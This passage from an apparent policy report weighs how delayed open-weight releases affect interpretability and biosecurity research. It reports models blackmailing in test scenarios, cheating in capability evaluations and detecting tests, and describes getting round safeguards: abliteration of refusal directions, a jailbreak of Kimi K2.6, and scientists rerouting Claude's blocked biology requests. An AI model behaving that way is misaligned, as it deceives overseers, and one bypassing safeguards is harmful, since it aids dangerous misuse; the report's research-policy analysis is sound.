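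UK AISI then tried a method Anthropic had used on Claude, steering a model away from the idea that it is being tested to see whether it behaves worse. It ran GLM-5 through a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. It also tried control directions unrelated to tests, such as one made from sentences about where books are placed. These changed the rate of blackmail as much as the intended direction did, according to Smith in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary. If that is right, a change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that the model had been reacting to the test.

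In contrast, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's earlier finding that suppressing one test-related direction in a Claude model that followed Opus 4.5 moderately increased misbehaviour, while random controls had much smaller effects. Both results may be correct, since they concern different models and scenarios. Outsiders can examine GLM-5 to find out why the controls mattered there, but they can't repeat Anthropic's experiment on Claude.

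*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covered 35 open models from seven families. Probes could tell test prompts from ordinary use, usually best slightly before the middle of the network. But in the three models where the researchers steered a single layer, it hardly changed behaviour, shifting the score by at most 0.017. The researchers concluded that they had to change several layers at once. No developer sells access that would have allowed this survey, and a single developer's staff could not have done it on competitors' closed models.

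Researchers need more than the final weights to answer some questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and four versions of Olmo 3, whose developer publishes copies from successive stages of training. This let the researchers compare the model before and after each stage. Most open developers publish only the final version, so researchers can't make this comparison with the strongest models even when the weights are released immediately.

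### Whether findings carry over to newer models

A delay in open weights leaves researchers with the previous generation of models. How much they lose depends partly on how many of their findings still hold for the next generation.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the activations of different models on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity was 0.875 in the layers before the models settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. Findings about how models take in text and recall facts should therefore carry over well between models, but findings about the later stages of reasoning, which often interest safety researchers most, probably won't.

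A model's design may matter more than its age or size. Language models use components called attention heads to move information between words. In older models, each head usually does all its own calculations, while in many newer ones, groups of heads share some calculations to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studied three kinds of circuit (groups of components that carry out a task together) in six models. In the newer design, circuits were in one or two heads and failed cleanly when researchers disabled those heads. In the older design, circuits were spread over many heads, regardless of model size.

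*Convergence Without Understanding* also found a difference between the two designs, but apparently in the opposite direction. The most influential head changed up to 43–63% of answers in older designs and 20% in the newer one. Together, the two papers suggest that a result from an old design needs checking on a new one, but they don't settle which design is easier to study.

Even models with the same design can differ internally if they are trained from different random starting points. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous word in small models trained this way. The heads developed at similar times in training, and earlier in larger models, but not always in the same place. Researchers can expect to find the same kind of head in a new model, but they have to locate it again.

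Researchers who deliberately build flawed models to practise on face a similar problem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how well interpretability tools work on such a model depends strongly on how the researchers trained it. A tool that works on a model trained to deceive may fail on one that learned to deceive by accident.

So researchers can develop methods on an older model, but it is a poor basis for certifying a newer one. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that leading models differ enough in training data and design to need separate analysis. UK AISI's work on GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 suggests that some behaviour appears only in the most capable models, so researchers with only smaller models could not have studied it.

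### What a delay costs in practice

A delay of a few months would barely affect much published work. *Whose Effect Is It?*, an interpretability paper from November 2026, used GPT-2 (2019), the Pythia models (2023), and Qwen, Llama and Gemma models from 2024. The newest model in Goyal's study was about 20 months old. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* deliberately used recent models, but only ones that would run on a single chip, so delaying the release of a trillion-parameter model would not slow that kind of team.

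Delays can still slow researchers who use old models, because they often wait for somebody to build tools and datasets for a new model before they use it. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a set of ready-made tools for examining Gemma 3, about nine months after the model. Delaying the weights by six months would probably delay the tools by six months too.

The loss is easiest to see for a study of one particular model that people are already using. Suppose a developer sells hosted access from the first day and publishes the weights τ months later. A study takes *s* months once researchers have the weights, and customers use the model for *L* months before they move to a newer one. The findings are then useful while the model is in service for

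*L* − τ − *s* months

or not at all if the result is negative. With a service life of 12 months, the formula gives:

| Delay in weights | Study takes 1 month | Study takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 6 months |
| Two weeks | 10.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Three months | 8 months | 3 months |
| Six months | 5 months | 0 |

UK AISI's first result on GLM-5 fits the middle column, and many academic projects take at least as long as those in the right-hand column. The service life is a guess, and knowledge about a retired model may still help with its successor. But the table suggests that a two-week delay like Z.ai's does researchers very little harm, while a six-month delay could make slower studies useless to the people relying on the model.

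The weights of closed models such as Claude and GPT are never released, so the table doesn't apply to them. Outside researchers instead study open models of similar ability, which come out some months later. Any delay by open developers adds to that lag.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research, and for evaluating and comparing models, because providers don't disclose enough for others to trust the results. Even if only closed models were state of the art, it argues, a high reported score would not be a good enough reason to choose one. That is sensible advice for general questions about language models, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether this year's most capable model behaves safely.

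### Who can look inside a model that outsiders can't download

Several groups can do some of this work while the weights stay private.

| Group or route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own researchers | Any experiment on the newest model | Outsiders can't repeat it |
| Government institutes | Tests of closed models before release | The developer decides what to share |
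| Embedded evaluators | Work on the developer's premises | Few people, on agreed terms |
| Remote white-box services | Reading and changing activations from outside | So far mainly open models |

Developers' own researchers do some of the most ambitious interpretability work. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic claimed in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* that the internal representations a model can put into words work as a kind of shared workspace. Outsiders without Claude's weights can look for such a workspace in an open model, but if they don't find one, they won't know whether the claim is wrong or Claude is different.

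Government institutes get early access to closed models, but much of their published work on them relies on observing their behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no instances of sabotage. But the models, when asked, could reliably tell safety tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence than it appears.

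Behavioural tests can still reveal a lot without access to weights. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Researchers can catch a model exploiting a badly designed task without seeing its activations, but they need activations more when they want to explain why a model behaves well.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that text-only access is typical of current third-party evaluations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, decided that it could learn little about the alignment of the later Claude model without substantial further experiments. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no white-box access. Anthropic's staff, who had it, went on to test what happened when they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

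Embedding evaluators inside companies could narrow this gap. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. How much this helps depends on the terms, as the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion shows. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under conditions like these, an embedded team may learn less about a closed model than a graduate student can learn about an open one.

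Remote services are the closest substitute for downloading weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large models on shared computers in the United States. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, such as adding a direction at layer 20, and NDIF runs it on the full model and returns the results. NDIF offers several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Its publicly funded computers are open to researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can run the software on their own hardware.

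Today the service mainly helps people who lack chips. Bau Lab, the university group behind it, also presents it as a middle way between open and closed release, because researchers can probe and modify a model without holding its weights. A developer that wanted to delay releasing its weights by three months could put its model on such a service from the first day. Researchers could train probes and try steering during the delay. They would mainly lose experiments that require long training runs or a private copy.

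Giving researchers access to a model's internals without its weights also has risks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and the signals used in training can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including weights. A user who can change activations can also suppress refusals. The provider would need to vet users and limit what they take away, which is easier for a few hundred researchers than for the public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes releasing models in tiers for similar reasons, with more openness as the evidence of safety improves.

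The delays to GPT-2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 differed somewhat from this. Neither Moonshot AI nor Z.ai publicly reported offering outside researchers a view of the activations.

### Why this differs from the cyber case

When a delay slows a hospital's security team, an intruder may use those months to get ahead, but interpretability researchers aren't racing attackers in this way. A criminal with an older model gains nothing when a probe study comes out five months late, so it makes little sense to ask whether the delay slows researchers "as much as attackers". The delay matters because people are using the model in the meantime, and any hidden fault stays hidden longer.

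While waiting for weights, a research group can usually develop methods on the model it already has and apply them to the new one later. Unlike defenders, it isn't protecting a network from attackers in the meantime. But the delay in what researchers learn harms the whole public, including people who would never download a model. The harm also grows if companies deploy models more widely, or give them more control, before anyone outside has examined them.

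White-box research can also help attackers, and Barez and colleagues include malicious use among its risks. The usual technique for making an "abliterated" model came from a 2024 interpretability finding that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Once researchers published this, anyone with a model's weights could remove the direction. But attackers can apply published methods like this to whichever open model they have, so withholding one new model does little to stop them beyond keeping that model out of their reach.

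### Research on safer open weights

Researchers who try to make open models that stay safe after release need weights because of the same dangers that motivate the delay. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two main tasks for this work: building models that resist harmful retraining, especially by choosing the training data carefully, and testing open models as an attacker would, by fine-tuning them for harmful uses.

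Some safety research involves altering the model. A researcher who can only send text to a model can check whether it refuses a dangerous request, but not whether an hour of retraining would remove the refusal. UK AISI altered models in this way and found that a few dozen examples could undo current protections.

Much of this safety work can go ahead on older models. Researchers developing a tamper-resistance method can compare protected and unprotected copies of last year's Qwen. Filtering the training data is harder to study this way because it means training a new model from scratch, which takes data and computing power that few outsiders have. The newest open weights don't help with that.

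Researchers most need the newest weights when they want to check whether a particular release is safe enough, but immediate publication comes too late for that. The best time to test GLM-5.3 would have been during its two-week delay, with outside researchers free to retrain a copy on Z.ai's machines. If they had removed the protections in an afternoon, Z.ai could have delayed the release further or changed the model. For these researchers, a delay could be better than no delay if they have white-box access while it lasts.

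Developers may not arrange this on their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. A developer that lets outsiders attack its model before release pays for the computing, risks a leak and may miss a launch date. Customers who want a capable model they can modify may not reward it for doing so.

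## Biosecurity groups and their need for model access

Biosecurity groups mostly use models as tools for other work, such as spotting dangerous DNA orders, tracking outbreaks and designing treatments. Much of that work relies on specialised models whose weights are already public, so withholding a large language model's weights probably delays these groups less than it delays interpretability researchers, who study the models themselves.

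### The models that biological defenders use

Research laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. IFP, an American think tank, calls these orders the best point to stop a biological attack, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic germ depends on synthetic DNA. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how companies check them. Software compares the DNA in each order, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. Companies may also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

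Biosecurity researchers test this screening by trying to get simulated orders past it. Other groups use AI to watch for outbreaks. *The Future of AI and Biology*, an overview by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gives the example of models that look for signs of disease in large datasets, including social media. AI also helps to design treatments. In one study, scientists used it to create two new proteins that neutralise snake toxins. Every mouse given a deadly toxin mixed with the proteins survived, according to Popular Science's *Scientists use AI to create completely new anti-venom proteins*.

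These groups use two kinds of model. General language models such as Claude or Kimi K3 answer questions, summarise papers and help plan experiments. Biological design models learn from data such as protein sequences and propose new proteins. These design models are usually much smaller than the largest language models, and many are open source, as Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* points out.

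An AI agent can also operate biological design models for its user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent and a design model together may have capabilities that tests of either alone would miss. A new language model could therefore affect biology just by making existing design models easier to use.

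Nobody seems to have measured how far each kind of defensive work depends on new weights, but the tools involved suggest the following:

| Work | What it mostly uses | Likely cost of withholding a new language model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Databases and matching software | Little |
| Testing the screening | Open design models | Little, unless developers withhold design models too |
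| Detecting outbreaks | Models trained on health and other public data | Little |
| Designing vaccines and treatments | Design models, plus language models for planning and analysis | Some, if hosted models refuse the work |

### How researchers tested and repaired DNA screening

In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing a workshop case study on whether AI could redesign a harmful protein so that it kept its structure but screening software no longer recognised it.

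In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source design software to produce variants of harmful proteins and ran them through the screening tools that DNA companies use. They generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool caught only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

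The researchers then worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the tools. They published only when the patches were in wide use.

eWeek reported that upgrades raised average detection to 72%, while an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives 97%. The 97% counts only variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein, while the 72% seems to cover a wider set. The higher figure is more relevant to safety, because a variant that doesn't work is harmless. But it depends on those computer measures, which the researchers didn't check by making physical proteins.

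Some of them later tested whether four of the patched tools could recognise short fragments of the redesigned sequences. Two did so reliably without further changes, exceeding the standard in the US government's screening framework, and upgrades improved the other two. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports these results but still calls for new kinds of screening.

The design software was public throughout those ten months, so somebody else could have found the weakness, and only secrecy protected the DNA companies. Open software may also explain why defenders found it when they did, since two scientists preparing for a workshop could start without asking permission. Vetted access might have served them equally well, but a committee would have had to approve an attempt to disguise toxins before anyone knew there was a problem.

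Patches only help where companies screen their orders. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that most screening is still voluntary and uneven. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. If 80% did, with tools that caught 97% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random provider would have a 78% chance of being caught. IFP's estimate depends on attackers not knowing which companies don't screen, because anyone who knew could avoid the check entirely. Governments could close the gap by making screening compulsory, which requires no access to model weights.

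### What language models did for beginners

The best public evidence on inexperienced attackers is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. About half had only the internet, and the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody gave either group protocols or technical help.

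The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so, compared with five of the 76 without:

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast for this result by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

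So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. A small negative effect is therefore also possible.

People with language models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

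The researchers made the trial easier than a real attempt in some ways, by supplying a working laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the tasks. However, participants had only four hours of training with the models and couldn't study at home, while a determined person could practise for a year. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

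The researchers switched off the providers' safety classifiers, so participants had help closer to what a downloaded model would give. Publishing the weights of mid-2025 models would therefore probably not have helped beginners much. The trial can't show what 2026 models would add, or how much they would help trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It did not include skilled people without a state laboratory's resources, who may be the ones in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

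### Later assessments by developers

In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous in biology as they could make it. They concluded that it was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and might add slightly to what existing open models could do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the 2025 models the company tested were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. For its recent models, the evidence was no longer certain and the company could not give the same assurance, but it did not claim to have shown that they were dangerous.

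The security company Mindgard spent a week getting round the safeguards of Kimi K2.6, an open model. The model then produced dangerous information on subjects including biological weapons, according to CBS News. The novice trial is a reason to interpret this result cautiously, because a model can produce convincing text without enabling its reader to do the laboratory work.

### Misuse that Anthropic found on its own service

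In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. All of the scientists had bypassed its regional restrictions. Anthropic withheld their names and did not claim that they intended harm.

- **A reseller platform.** The platform served dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions. In May, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more dangerous.
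- **Bird flu research.** A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how the virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help.
- **Pox viruses.** A customer of another reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
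- **Venoms and toxins.** Two researchers worked on designs that could lead to medicines or to poisons. The classifiers barely interfered, because Anthropic had built them mainly to keep beginners away from known biological weapons.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

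Anthropic could see this work and restrict the bird flu researcher to weaker models only because the scientists were using its machines. Its bans were less effective than its filters. The reseller platform returned within days, and its developer rerouted sensitive biology questions to other models that refused less often. In Commey's terms, these scientists already had a substitute, so withholding one model's weights would do little to slow them.

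Distillation may give such laboratories another route. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the stronger model's answers concern biology. The company has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but if the finding is right, open developers could pass on biological skills without intending to.

### Biologists whom hosted models refuse

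Filters that block weapons research can also block vaccine research, because both may require the same information. Anthropic restricted a wide range of questions about this shared information in Fable 5. There seems to be no published measurement of how often hosted models refuse legitimate biologists, though such measurements exist for security work.

The reseller case provides some indirect evidence. The platform's developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks, and the developers wrote extra software to get round those blocks. Some scientists evidently find refusals disruptive enough to look elsewhere. But the case involved research that Anthropic had good reason to worry about, so we can't tell from it how much harmless work the filters stop.

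Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably separate good uses from bad ones in highly technical biology. It also concluded that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users, whose accounts and institutions it would check, and that it would keep some data to detect misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andy Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former American defence official, also wants to limit such models to trusted researchers and, in particular, to keep them from scientists in Russia, China and North Korea. Legitimate researchers in those countries would lose access too, and a small laboratory elsewhere might struggle to prove its credentials.

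The screening study is a working example of vetted access, though to research data and code rather than a general model. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers apply to IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on biological safety, and state their identity, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be, and approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The rules allow material to be released once the risk has fallen. Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the programme running.

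Developers could treat design models similarly. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* lists possible safeguards, including access control, usage logs, refusals and limits on training data. Of these, limits on training data hold up best once the weights are public, as with language models.

This is one reason to control the most dangerous data instead of the model. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, builds on a call for such controls that more than 100 researchers endorsed. If the controls worked, developers might safely publish the weights of models trained on everything else. Scientists who study the most dangerous pathogens would still need vetted access to the restricted data, or to a model trained on it.

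### Why biology may differ from cybersecurity

A browser maker can ship a fix within a week, but a new vaccine takes much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccine to pass clinical trials received British authorisation in December 2020, almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and most people waited longer for a dose. Even so, 11 months is much longer than the open-weight lag that UK AISI measured in cyber skills. Defenders also can't design a vaccine against an engineered germ they have never seen.

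A few months' delay is therefore probably too short to develop a countermeasure against a particular threat. Defenders could use it for more general protection, such as extending DNA screening, improving outbreak detection and stockpiling protective equipment. In June, Anthropic (2026) urged governments to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out. This work can start now, without the newest weights.

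Publishing weights too early could also do more harm in biology than in cybersecurity. Nobody can recall published weights in either field, but a contagious germ could spread to people far from the original attack before any treatment existed. This strengthens the case for testing a model's biological capabilities before release, and for withholding the weights for longer, or indefinitely, if the tests find dangerous capabilities.

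Attackers also face physical delays, because they need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The novice trial suggests that language models had not removed these obstacles by mid-2025. Someone who downloads a strong cyber model can start attacking the same day, but a biological attack takes much more preparation, which gives governments some time to react if they notice it.

Biological defence also depends less than cybersecurity does on thousands of separate teams. Each hospital has to protect its own network, but an improvement to one screening tool helps every DNA company that uses it, and a successful vaccine can protect people worldwide. A small number of vetted groups could do much of the work that needs the strongest models. Broad access to weights therefore seems less important to biological defence than to cybersecurity, as long as the vetting doesn't exclude the people with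 the best ideas.

### Researchers who need the weights

Some biosecurity researchers think screening of synthetic nucleic acids will soon depend on the kind of AI that threatens it. Current tools check sequences for similarity to known hazards, and they flag some harmless ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that they can also miss a hazardous sequence that resembles nothing in the databases, and argues that screening should consider what a sequence does. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* expects the solution to require "the very same technology" that undermines current screening.

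If so, DNA companies will need design models as capable as those available to attackers. They may also want to run those models themselves, because customers' orders can reveal unpublished research. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free screening service that keeps orders private and works with the benchtop machines laboratories use to make their own DNA. Its developers expect it to hold back widespread access to pandemic agents for many years, but they expect protein design to gradually make it less effective.

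These needs don't necessarily require public weights. DNA companies are identifiable businesses, so a developer could license a model to them under contract. Independent testers are harder to identify in advance, and the Microsoft scientists' discovery shows what they can contribute. Open design models also have large benefits outside security, such as in medicine. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* quotes a participant who hoped that providing a fix would prevent a "knee-jerk reaction" against useful tools.

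Constellation Research goes further, arguing that controlling access to AI or data won't prevent misuse because people could use existing data without AI. But a model can greatly reduce the time and skill needed, and the screening study showed that design software can produce variants not found in any database.

For design models, the value of a delay depends mostly on whether testers have the model while the public waits. Suppose a new model's designs can get past DNA screening, and fixing the screening tools takes ten months, as it did in the Microsoft study. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the tools are vulnerable for ten months. If it waits six months without giving testers access, the same ten months of vulnerability start later. If it gives testers the model at the start of the delay, the tools are vulnerable for only four months after release, unless another developer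 publishes a comparable model first.
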